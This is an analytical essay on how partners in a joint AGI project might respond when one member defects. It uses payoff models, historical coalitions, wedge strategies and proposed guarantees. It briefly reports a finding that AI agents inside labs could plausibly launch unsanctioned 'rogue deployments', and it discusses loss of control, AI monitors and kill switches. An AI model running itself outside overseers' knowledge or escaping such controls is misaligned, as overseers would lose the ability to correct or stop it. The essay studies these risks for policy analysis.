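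Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions that people use to justify racing. If superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, and if rivals know this and put survival first, they should see the project as a threat to their existence. They might risk a limited attack in the hope of avoiding a full nuclear war. The leader escapes this danger only if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals don't understand what is at stake or think they can still win the race.

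The remaining members would understand the stakes and know where to look for a secret project. They might think they could still win, which would make an attack less likely. But Katzke and Futerman write about great powers such as the United States and China, so they have less reason to consider states that are too weak to attack. A partner without long-range weapons or a strong cyber force might accept their whole argument and still be unable to act on it.

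Even a partner able to attack the defector might prefer to join it. Suppose a successful attack would leave the partner independent but so damaged by war that the result was worth 5 instead of 7. Since the attack could fail, its expected value would be below 5, while joining early would guarantee 5. An attack would make sense only for a government that expected much worse treatment from the defector.

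Some American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Jacob Stokes of CNAS wants US agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or military strikes to keep China from reaching AGI. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026) quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who said that bombing data centres over how China might use them would be extremely reckless, and warned of war between two nuclear powers.

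Stokes has proposed preparing for such a strike, and no government has announced that it would carry one out. The discussion shows that people who take a decisive lead seriously also begin to consider preventive attack. It is weaker evidence of how the defector's former partners would behave, because they might have friends, citizens and equipment inside the target buildings.

If the partners attacked too early, they could also start a war over a lead that would have faded, but if they waited for proof that the lead would last, the defector might have copied its models to other sites or learned to defend them. The defector's engineers would keep what they had learned even if its data centres were destroyed, so an attack would probably gain the partners months or years, and they would need a plan for using that time.

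### If the defector might lose control of its AI

The worst outcome considered so far is submission to another state. But the defector might also lose control of the AI that gave it the lead, in which case its allies might be no safer than its enemies.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in a decisive AI lead should also take seriously the danger of losing control of the AI, because an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. They add that such a lead would require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest, and that racing leaves less time for precautions. They do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

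Evidence from current systems is limited but not reassuring. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without people's knowledge. Doing so is far easier than defeating a superpower, but the finding gives governments a concrete reason to ask what a more capable system might do.

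The risk could change a partner's choice even when resistance would probably fail. Take the government that puts *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.2, and suppose that a loss of control would cost it another 100 points whichever side it was on. If *c* is the probability that a victorious defector loses control, then

join early: 5 − 80*c*

resist: 2.5 − 64*c*.

Resisting reduces this danger because it has a one-in-five chance of preventing the defector's victory. It is the better choice if *c* is above about 15.5%. A government that puts *c* at 5% should still join, and one that thinks the danger is science fiction will not consider *c* at all. Disagreement about the safety of AI could therefore split partners that agreed about everything else.

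Resistance might also increase the danger. If the five cut off supplies or threatened an attack, the defector might skip safety tests to finish sooner. In this example, a government that puts *c* at 20% narrowly prefers to resist, but if it expects the pressure to raise *c* to 22%, it should join instead. Some members might then want to offer the defector help with safety in return for inspections, although others would see that as helping it win.

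Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control and assumes that AI works reliably. His estimates of the economic rewards of leading therefore apply only if disaster is avoided, and a partner that relied on them alone would overestimate the value of joining.

### What war games can add

No joint AGI project has broken up, so war games are one of the few ways to watch people make decisions in a similar situation. The best-known AI game is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop, use and regulate the technology. Its facilitators published their observations in 2024, after 43 games over four years. They describe races that made the situation less stable, and international agreements that players reached but struggled to maintain.

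This fits the idea that cooperation becomes fragile when players expect a large advantage from winning. But the facilitators were summarising patterns they had noticed, not running a controlled experiment. The designers also decided in advance how quickly AI could progress and what it could do, so the game cannot show whether a real lead would become decisive. Players face no real consequences if they lose, which may make them bolder than ministers would be.

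*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario from RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises. Participants face an acute crisis for American security or the economy that is also a sign of larger changes to come. With someone playing the National Security Advisor, they work out what the crisis means and how the United States should respond. This format is good for finding gaps in one government's plans, but it cannot show what several allied governments would do because all the participants are advising the same one.

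Neither game starts with a joint project that one member has abandoned. To test the partners' choices, the organisers would need players to represent five separate governments. They would have to give each government a different and incomplete estimate of the defector's lead, and let the defector make private offers. They could then repeat the game with the same payoffs but a shared estimate. If the players resisted more often the second time, that would be evidence that uncertainty, as well as fear or greed, had kept them from resisting together.

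## Could the remaining members hold a coalition together?

Five governments that agreed about the defector's lead would still have to form a coalition and keep it together while the defector tried to break it up. Some recent proposals for governing AI assume that states could do something similar. One bases this assumption on wartime alliances between bitter rivals.

### When enemies joined forces

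*The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the strongest case that rivals can hold a coalition together. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, lists seven coalitions in which rivals fought a common enemy. In 481 BC Athens, Sparta and other Greek cities put aside their quarrels to fight the Persian king Xerxes. In 1936 China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war that had lasted about ten years to resist Japan. MIRI argues that governments have to drop old rivalries when a threat is serious enough. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in June 1941.

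A coalition also gives its members confidence that they can win, which they may need before they commit their resources. In the threshold game, doubts about each other could keep all five members from resisting, so this confidence could matter as much as the extra strength. The five would also have the advantage of already being partners, which Churchill and Stalin lacked.

But most of these coalitions formed after the danger was plain. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany for almost two years before Hitler attacked it, and the United States entered the war only after Pearl Harbor. Japan had seized Manchuria five years before the Chinese truce, and even then one of the Nationalist leader's own generals had to kidnap him to get him to agree. The Greeks formed their league sooner, while Xerxes was still assembling his army, although Persia had already invaded once, nine years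 earlier.

The Soviet Union and China survived their delays because they could lose huge territories and keep fighting, an advantage the five partners would lack. The list is also one-sided because it includes only coalitions that formed. Thebes and several other Greek cities fought for Persia, and Qin's last rivals never united.

MIRI concedes that people could object to the analogy because the threat from superintelligence may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer and hopes this will happen in time. The five partners could hardly object that the threat isn't external, since a defector is a foreign state, but they could still doubt how large its lead was and whether they could stop it.

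A state can also offer one coalition member a separate peace, which an uncontrolled superintelligence probably wouldn't do. Persia tried this in the winter of 480–479 BC, when its commander offered an alliance and more territory to Athens, the Greek coalition's most valuable member, which had the largest fleet. The Athenians refused, but when the Spartan army was slow to arrive, they warned Sparta that they might have to come to terms with Persia. Sparta then marched, and the coalition held together and won the decisive battle at Plataea.

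Coalitions last only as long as the threat does, as MIRI also points out. This is a problem for an embargo, because success makes the defector look less dangerous, and if the members then relax, the defector's lead may start growing again. The Chinese truce broke down even before the threat ended. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, more than four years before Japan surrendered.

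Coalition members also start thinking about what will follow victory, as the Allies did when they planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. The five would have to agree on who would control the project after they stopped the defector. Otherwise the weaker members might fear that the strongest of them would break away next.

### Coalitions with and without the superpowers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect these two countries' influence to bring in nearly all the others, with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for those that need persuading, and sanctions if necessary. In a reply to critics, MIRI adds that the coalition does not need to include every country if it controls advanced chips,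 the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

If either superpower defected, this plan would lose one of its two leaders. The remaining members would then have to decide whether to accept the other superpower as their leader, and some might fear it more than the defector.

Amadori and his co-authors start with a coalition that includes neither superpower. Their earlier model, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, covers middle powers, states with real economic or military weight but no realistic chance of leading in frontier AI alone. These states lose diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy. They may resort to a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping it will respect their sovereignty once it has a decisive advantage. As an alternative, the group has since designed an agreement whose members would try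 to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Until then, governments can show they are willing to take part without taking on the full burden or provoking a superpower. Once it takes effect, members restrict AI trade with outsiders and impose penalties that increase with the danger of an outsider's research, up to complete economic isolation. All members impose each penalty together, so any retaliation falls on all of them. In extreme cases, they may treat AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence.

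The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet than the economic one. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan together have nearly a fifth of the world's output but less than 6% of its people. If a joint AGI project of rich democracies lost one member, the rest would therefore need at least one very populous partner from outside the project. The European Union and India together, for example, would roughly meet both conditions.

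The delayed start removes much of the risk of resisting alone. In the threshold game, if stopping the defector takes all five members, each has to be about 87% sure of every other member before it resists. Under a pledge that binds nobody until all five have signed, a member that signs gets 7 if the others do too. If any of them refuses, it still gets the 4 it would have got without signing, provided the defector doesn't punish it for trying. It should therefore sign however little it trusts the others.

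A pledge does less against free riding. If three members are enough and the pledge takes effect after three signatures, the other two would still rather stay out and get 10. Requiring all five signatures would solve this, because the plan would fail if anyone stayed out. But it would also let the defector block the plan by winning over a single government. If the threshold were too low, with the pledge taking effect after three signatures when winning took four members, those three would be committed to a fight they would lose. Amadori's group chose 20% as enough to put real pressure on a superpower, not as an estimate of what it would take to stop one.

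The group also hopes the coalition will grow by itself. As more states join, outsiders lose more trade, and each superpower could eventually do great harm to the other by joining. The same incentive could help the five partners, because a superpower outside the project would have its own reasons to help contain the defector.

However, the group concedes that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, because the superpower may accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory. A critic suggested that this would be true if leaders expected superintelligence in two to five years. Amadori agreed that the point was reasonable, but thought economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. A defector with a near-decisive lead would already be in the position the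 critic described, which is another reason for partners to agree on penalties before anyone defects.

A related proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, relies less on governments acting together. An international body would gather most frontier computing power in a few monitored facilities, but its member states would keep their own means of stopping dangerous work. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could trigger remote off switches. As a last resort, a state with the necessary weapons could attack a facility on its own. The strategy suggests that France, Britain and the EU take the lead. It also recommends warnings with deliberately vague thresholds, whereas the middle-power agreement relies on red lines that everyone knows in advance.

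Vague thresholds let governments judge each case, but they also give a hesitant partner an excuse to say that the defector hasn't crossed the threshold yet. Known red lines make that excuse harder to use. The off switches avoid this problem because two or three determined members could use them without waiting for the rest. But like the kill switches discussed earlier, they wouldn't work on chips outside the system.

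### How the defector could split the coalition

In political science, a "wedge strategy" is an attempt to break up a hostile alliance or stop it from forming. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the most effective wedge strategies offer concessions to selected opponents. With such concessions, an expansionist state can persuade potential members of a coalition to leave the resistance to others, stay out of the conflict or change sides. In 1939 Hitler offered Stalin territory in Eastern Europe, which kept the Soviet Union from joining Britain and France against him.

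Crawford argues that rewards are more likely to work if the state offering them asks for little and wants the other side to keep doing what it already does. His *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* examines how Britain, with American support, offered economic aid to a nearly bankrupt Spain for staying out of World War II. Crawford concludes that Spain would not have stayed out without the British effort. A defector from the AGI project could likewise start with a member that hadn't yet joined the embargo and pay it to keep holding off.

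Threats are riskier than rewards, because they can frighten a state into working more closely with its allies. Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputes this and considers coercion and reward equally workable. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, 2022) examines nine cases, six of them recent Chinese or Russian efforts against American alliances. Some involved subversion, meaning interference in the target country's domestic politics.

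| Method | Cases | Succeeded | Mixed result | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats or subversion only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rewards, alone or with threats or subversion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four failed attempts in the first row strengthened the opposing alliance. Australia, for example, moved much closer to the United States after years of Chinese pressure. This supports Crawford, but there are only nine cases, and in the six recent ones the state under pressure could turn to a superpower for protection. The defector's partners might have no such protector, so threats could work better against them than this record suggests.

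A state can also spoil a successful threat by asking for too much. In 1905 Germany challenged French claims in Morocco to show France that Britain would not help. The French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered to negotiate. Germany insisted on an international conference instead, and France won there after giving Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain benefits in return for their support. The crisis left France and Britain closer than before.

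Whether a bribe works depends largely on what Wallsh and colleagues call reward power, the ability to give a state what it most wants. Egypt left the Soviet camp in the 1970s because the United States could get Israel to return the Sinai Peninsula and the Soviet Union couldn't. A defector with the best AI would have great reward power over a government that wanted economic growth or new medicines, but less over one that mainly wanted a say in how the technology developed, which the other partners could offer more easily.

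The defector would also have to choose whom to bribe. In the earlier example of unequal members, the coalition could still win after losing two of its four small members, but not after losing the large one, which makes equipment that the defector can't replace. So the defector could break the coalition by bribing either the large member or three small ones, and it would be better off bribing the large member even if that cost nearly as much as bribing the three small ones.

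The coalition could also make offers to keep its members. Suppose resistance in the threshold game requires all five equal members, and the defector offers one of them neutrality on terms worth 9. Successful resistance is worth only 7 to each member, so that member would leave, and each of the other four would get 4 instead of 7. If the four were certain that all five would succeed together, they could offer the fifth up to 12 in total to stay, and a little over 2 would be enough. But if all five together had only a 60% chance of success, resisting would be worth 4.2 to each. The four would then gain only 0.8 in total from keeping the fifth, which would want 4.8 to stay. Doubt about winning therefore increases the offer needed to keep a member and reduces what the others are willing to offer.

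Decision rules can make the defector's task easier. Lee (2022), in an event summary also titled *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, reports Crawford's warning that a rival can gain a great deal in NATO by winning over one ally, even a very weak one, because any member can veto a joint decision. The table shows how many partners the defector would need to win over to block a decision in a project that began with six members, if the defector always voted in its own favour.

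| Votes needed for action | Partners the defector must win over |
|---|---|
| 2 of 6 (about the 30% rule for off switches) | 4 |
| 3 of 6 | 3 |
| 4 of 6 (two thirds) | 2 |
| 5 of 6 (all the remaining members) | 1 |

A low threshold best protects the coalition against bribery. But two members could also use it to halt everyone's work over a minor quarrel, which might give the others a reason to leave. A project could limit this danger by reserving the low threshold for a proven breach, if its members agreed beforehand on what counts as proof.

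The defector might also weaken the coalition without bribing anyone, by making all its partners an offer that divides them. Crawford and Vu (2021), in *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy*, argue that states can split their opponents by offering to limit weapons, because such offers change how threatening and trustworthy the state making them appears. The defector could propose inspections of its data centres or a cap on military AI. Some partners might then think the danger had passed, while others suspected the defector of stalling.

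### Pressure on one government at a time

The critic of the middle-power agreement also doubted that its members could share the burden of retaliation. The United States, he argued, could press each government separately and make it attractive to leave early. Amadori called this a good point that his group hadn't had time to address in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the agreement would mainly need members that were deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to tempt a government to leave if it believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would leave its state existing in name only.

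Heavy penalties work only if the coalition survives to impose them, and they could also discourage states from joining. In the threshold game, a better way to hold members together is the belief that accommodation would end their independence, because a member that expects nothing from accommodation should resist even if success is unlikely. But the defector could weaken this belief by treating its first few dependents well. A government that sees a neighbour prospering under the defector's protection may stop fearing accommodation.

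Recent trade disputes support the critic. According to Shidore (2026), in *Can Middle Powers Gel?*, practically every state negotiated alone when the United States imposed sweeping tariffs in 2025, and many accepted disadvantageous deals. He argues that middle powers find it hard to unite partly because they are near different great powers and so fear different ones. A state that wants to check a powerful neighbour usually turns to another great power instead of to distant middle powers, as India has turned to the United States against China. Richer and poorer countries also disagree about climate policy, trade and migration. These disagreements would matter to any coalition of rich countries that needed India's population to reach the 20% threshold.

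Governments might stand together more firmly against a defector than against tariffs, which threaten a country's income but not its survival. Shidore does find a stronger reaction to American threats to annex Greenland, which alarmed Canada and Europe. But Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain had said much less shortly before, when the United States attacked Venezuela and seized its president. He infers that their interest in a coalition could fade if a later American president sought better relations with them. In Crawford's terms, that would be a wedge strategy based on rewards, and the United States might have to offer little more than politeness.

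Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing recognition that middle powers need to cooperate on AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can preserve some technological independence together, although none can match the United States or China alone. Preserving some independence is a much more modest aim than stopping a superpower. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* finds no "Middle Powers Movement", only states with overlapping interests that form small groups for particular purposes. Such a group might be enough for the five partners, because they would only have to agree about the defector.

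The defector could prepare to break away by signing separate deals with its partners while it was still a member. In IEP@BU's *Why Europe Risks Losing its Strategic Moment*, the political analyst Ian Bremmer warns that if middle powers don't act, the two largest powers will make bilateral arrangements across the developing world that others will find very hard to undo. A partner that ran its hospitals and tax office on the defector's AI would find it painful to join an embargo against the defector, even if it had promised to.

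Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain for access to American AI instead of resisting, and threaten to supply China with chips and chip-making equipment if the United States refuses. It expects their leverage to shrink the longer they wait. This plan could divide a coalition, because a government with something valuable to sell might do better alone than as one of five governments bargaining together. A reader asked whether middle powers would stay together or form separate relationships with the United States. If they split up, the plan works much less well for the weaker ones.

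### What a shared project would change

Unlike most new coalitions, the five partners would already have a council where their officials meet. In the earlier example, the partners spent five months agreeing on the embargo, and it took effect three months too late. If the council could agree in one month, the embargo would take effect just in time. However, the council would need a rule that let the other members meet and vote without the defector, which could otherwise use its seat to delay them.

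The remaining members' scientists would also have worked on the same models, so they could give their governments a shared estimate of the defector's lead, which would make it easier for the members to rely on each other. If they had no shared estimate, the defector could encourage each government to trust whichever estimate suited it.

Shared staff could hold the coalition together. Wallsh and colleagues advise allies to build ties between institutions such as their security services, because these ties can survive a change of leader. Engineers and officials who had worked together for years might continue to do so even after an election brought a less committed government to power in one of the five countries. But the defector's staff would have worked with them too, and could use those friendships to pass on offers or recruit the best engineers.

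For the remaining members, the greatest disadvantage of having worked with the defector would be how well it knew them. It would know which government resented its share of the project, which one depended most on imported energy and which minister had never believed in the danger. Qin had to send agents with bribes to rival courts to exploit such weaknesses, but the defector could have learned about many of them in ordinary meetings. It could also time its departure for an election or a trade dispute between two members.

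The defector would probably also have seen the partners' plans for responding to a breach. Secrecy would therefore protect the partners less than commitments that work even when the defector knows about them, such as automatic penalties and a fund to compensate the chip-equipment maker for lost sales. The partners would have to pay into that fund while the future defector was still a member and could object to it as a sign of distrust.

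## What could members gain by accommodating the defector, and would its promises hold?

A partner that received a private offer from the defector would want to know what it would gain by joining and whether the defector would keep its promises after winning. No government has had to judge such an offer from a state with a near-decisive lead in AI. But many states without frontier AI already bargain with the United States, and their deals give some idea of what the partners might ask for and what they might have to give in return.

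### How other states deal with the American lead

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has openly chosen the American side. In May 2025 the two countries' presidents attended the unveiling of the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest such deployment outside the United States. According to Chatham House, the UAE gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. Chatham House considers it a valued partner rather than a vassal because it had capital, energy and a useful location to offer.

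Both sides have since committed more to the arrangement. In July 2026 the United States let Emirati AI companies buy advanced chips freely, in recognition of the UAE's help in the war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. In return, G42, the Emirati company building the campus, must "become American" within nine months, Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. In November the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration on stopping the unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. So the UAE has won better access over time, but in exchange it has provided military help and given up some of its freedom to deal with others.

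South Korea has tried to avoid such a choice. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, explains that the country makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips and that over half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. It also depends on the United States for its security and for chip-making equipment. When Washington restricted exports of that equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers for its companies' Chinese factories, which gave the companies time to adjust. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers. South Korea has since sought closer ties with Washington while funding its own AI models, and it too signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tran treats delay as a form of insurance, but cautions that the outcome does not prove the government planned it.

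Chatham House says middle powers can specialise in something others need, align with a superpower, share resources with each other, or hedge. It thinks hedging suits states such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to combine several suppliers and face no immediate threat to their existence. A near-decisive lead could be such a threat, so a partner that had been hedging might have to stop just when it most wanted to keep its options open.

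The policy analyst Anton Leicht expects a similar narrowing. He argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that if the superpowers treat AI mainly as a commodity, a middle power needs only enough income to buy it. If they restrict access to it as a military asset, a middle power has to pick a patron and make itself indispensable and trustworthy. Leicht and Ball advise middle powers in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That could make a country richer whichever side it chose, but losing access would also hurt it more.

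In June 2026 America's allies found out how suddenly they could lose access to American AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that on 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to avoid breaching the order. About two weeks later Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

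The allies mostly responded by asking for access. G7 leaders discussed opening American models to "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. President Macron of France asked for wider access to Mythos, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. The EU joined Pax Silica while the controls were still in force. European governments were also building their own military AI, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports, and RUSI mentions a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model. One executive told Axios that the governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around" the rest.

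Britain's experience was milder. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models before their release, then reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access depended on Washington's permission, even though Britain is a close ally with a respected testing body.

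These cases suggest that governments that lose access to a leader's AI will first try to regain it and prepare alternatives, rather than rush to punish the leader. But the cases are weak evidence about a joint AGI project, because the United States had not broken away from one. It was also an ally of most of these states, its lead was not near-decisive, and the cut-off lasted 18 days. A defector would frighten its partners more and might leave them fewer alternatives.

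### What joining could be worth

The most immediate benefit would be protection against cyberattacks, because a model that finds flaws in software helps its users fix the flaws in their own systems before somebody exploits them. A partner shut out of the defector's best model would be vulnerable to the defector and to anyone else who obtained a similar model, which explains why European governments wanted Mythos so badly.

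The economic gains might be larger. Forethought argues that access to AI could be enough to keep middle powers economically important. The inventors of a general-purpose technology often collect only a small part of its value, because users have to combine it with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and brands. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so much of the benefit of American AI could go to other countries.

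That argument depends on several AI companies competing on price. A defector with a large lead could charge much more or withhold its models from industries it wanted for itself. Its partners' factories would also lose value if the defector's AI learned to design and run better ones.

Even then, a partner's citizens might be better off. Forethought imagines an outcome in which the United States produces 99% of world output. The other countries now produce about three quarters of it. If world output grew a hundredfold and their share fell to 1%, they would still produce about a third more than they do today. They would be richer but almost powerless, and a government considering an offer would have to decide how much the loss of power mattered. Voters who saw the rewards first might decide differently from the officials who would have to deal with the defector afterwards.

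### The Vassal's Wager

A partner that joined the defector would be making the "Vassal's Wager" that Amadori's group describes. The wager pays off only if the patron

- gets there first;
- keeps control of its AI;
- avoids a war that ruins its allies;
- respects its ally once nobody can force it to.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose a partner thinks the defector is 90% likely to win, 80% likely to keep control if it wins, 90% likely to avoid a ruinous war, and 60% likely to respect its allies if all else goes well. The chance of all four is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39%. If the partner thinks the defector is only 30% likely to respect its allies, the chance falls to about 19%.

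A low figure does not by itself make the wager foolish, because a partner that resisted could also suffer from an uncontrolled AI or a great war. The partner has to compare its chances if it joins with its chances if it resists. A near-decisive lead makes the first condition much easier to satisfy than it is for a middle power choosing between the United States and China today, so the main difference between joining and staying out is the last condition.

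Joining the defector can make the third condition harder to satisfy, because the defector's enemies may attack its allies. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026) report in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that the war with Iran has led the UAE to reconsider how and where it builds its huge AI campus. A partner that hosted the defector's data centres would give the defector's opponents, who might include the host's former partners, a reason to strike its territory.

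The fourth condition is the hardest to assess. A weak ally can normally go to a rival, close its ports or at least make itself hard to govern. In the case Amadori's group describes, the winner's AI takes away these options, so the ally stays independent only as long as the winner chooses.

### Why the defector's word may not be enough

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides can see a bargain that both prefer to a fight, but it fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break its promise. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) showed that this can cause a war even when both sides know each other's strength and intentions. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack. The rising state would be willing to promise better terms, but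 it has no way to bind itself to keep that promise.

Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) traced several causes of war to the same commitment problem. The risk of war is greatest when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. A slowly rising state can compensate the other side gradually, but one about to gain everything would have to hand over more now than it has.

The payoffs used earlier can show when the defector's promises matter. Suppose its lead will certainly become decisive unless the partners stop it, so that resisting is worth 7*s* to a partner, where *s* is the probability of success. The defector offers that partner benefits worth 2 now and promises another 8 after its victory. If it breaks the promise, the partner gets only 1 later. Let *h* be the probability that the defector keeps its word. Joining is then worth

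2 + 8*h* + (1 − *h*) = 3 + 7*h*.

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Value of resisting | Trust needed before the partner joins |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 | None |
| 60% | 4.2 | 17% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 37% |
| 100% | 7.0 | 57% |

The defector most needs its partners' trust while they can still stop it. Once their chance of stopping it falls below about 43%, a partner will join the defector even if it is sure of being betrayed, because it would still be better off than if it resisted and probably lost. The commitment problem therefore helps the coalition mainly early on.

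The defector could try to avoid the problem by delivering everything up front. If the chance of success is 80%, it would have to hand over 4.6 at once instead of 2. It might not have that much to spare during a race, and gifts of chips or models would strengthen a partner that could still change its mind.

A guarantee can also reduce the harm that a broken promise would do. Suppose the partner has its own power supply, a useful AI system and a nuclear deterrent, so that betrayal leaves it with 3 instead of 1. Joining is then worth 5 + 5*h*, and at an 80% chance of successful resistance the partner needs only 12% trust, down from 37%. Chatham House similarly advises states that align with a superpower to keep enough expertise at home to leave if the terms get worse. Unlike a treaty, these protections don't depend on the defector's good faith, but they are hard to build after the race has begun.

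### Guarantees the defector might offer

The partners could ask for at least six kinds of guarantee. For each, they need to know whether they could check it and whether it would still work after the defector had won.

| Guarantee | Who could check it | How a victorious defector could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access to models | The partner, but only for the models it receives | Cut off access or keep a better model |
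| Inspection of training goals | The partner's own AI experts | Retrain the model or build another |
| A veto over uses | Monitors inside the data centres | Run a copy elsewhere |
| Dependence on allied chips | The supplier, from its shipments | Stockpile chips, then make its own |
| Foreign-held kill switches | The holders, if they can test them | Disable them or move the work |
| An AI that refuses to subjugate allies | Perhaps nobody with confidence | Replace or destroy the AI, if it still can |

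**Shared access.** Forethought wants middle powers to get the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could make it costly for the AI companies to cut them off by hosting data centres, investing in the companies and becoming large customers, but this may not restrain the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic lost its foreign customers because of an order from Washington, regardless of its commercial interests.

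A full copy of the model weights would be safer, because the defector could not simply switch it off. But at the six-month doubling time used earlier, the copy would have only a sixteenth of the defector's capability after two years. The partner would also need enough chips to run it, and the model might be secretly loyal to the defector.

**Inspected training goals.** The partners might ask the defector to make respect for their sovereignty one of its AI's goals and to let their experts watch the training. The experts would need to understand what they were shown, so a government without an AI safety institute would have to build one or trust another state's. Tran points out that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it produces a particular answer. Governments therefore rely on audits and certificates, which show that developers followed a procedure. These are useful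 while the defector allows the audits, but it could expel the auditors after its victory, or have trained a second model that they never saw.

**A veto over uses.** The partners could review every instruction people gave the AI, rather than the AI's goals, and block any that threatened them. If the defector's AI received a million instructions a day and each took a minute to read, the partners would need more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day. In practice they would have to let another AI do most of the reading, and trust it. The defector would also have to show its military plans to foreigners. It might accept a veto over a few dangerous uses, such as attacks on power grids, but the veto would still cover only the data centres where the monitors worked.

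**Dependence on allied chips** is the easiest guarantee to check, because the supplier knows what it has shipped. The two sides could also exchange chips for access in small monthly batches, so that neither had to trust the other for long. Small batches often make a bargain safer, since whoever cheats loses all the later ones. But they work less well when both sides know that the exchange will end. Once the defector has the last shipment it needs, it has no reason to give access in return, so a careful supplier would refuse to send that shipment. The defector would then have no reason to give access for the shipment before it, and the same reasoning could undo each earlier exchange.

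Uncertainty about the date would help, because the defector might keep its promise in case it needed more chips. The bargain would probably still weaken as the defector built up its stock. In the earlier embargo example, installed chips kept the defector's work going for 12 months, so it could safely break its promise that long before it could do without its suppliers. The guarantee would also protect members unevenly, since those other than the equipment maker would be protected only if that member was willing to stop its exports for their sake.

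**Kill switches.** A deal that trades chips for access could collapse as soon as the defector had superintelligence. Forethought, which credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, suggests that allies hold kill switches they could use to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. Unlike the switches Forethought proposed for a joint project, these kill switches would have to keep working after one side had already cheated.

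The holders could verify that a switch existed, but they might not be able to test it fully without destroying something. They would also have to be willing to use it. If the defector cut their access by a tenth, blowing up its data centres would look absurd and might start a war. The defector could repeat the cut several times without giving them an obvious moment to act. Smaller switches that slowed or paused some of the machines would be a more believable threat, but as with the joint project's switches, the defector could escape them by moving its work elsewhere.

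Forethought's last safeguard is for the leading country's superintelligence to be designed never to attack the middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty, even if ordered to. The leading country could still grow as rich as it liked. Forethought argues, optimistically, that the United States would give up little under this arrangement, because it has no great wish to control these countries and would gain their cooperation in return.

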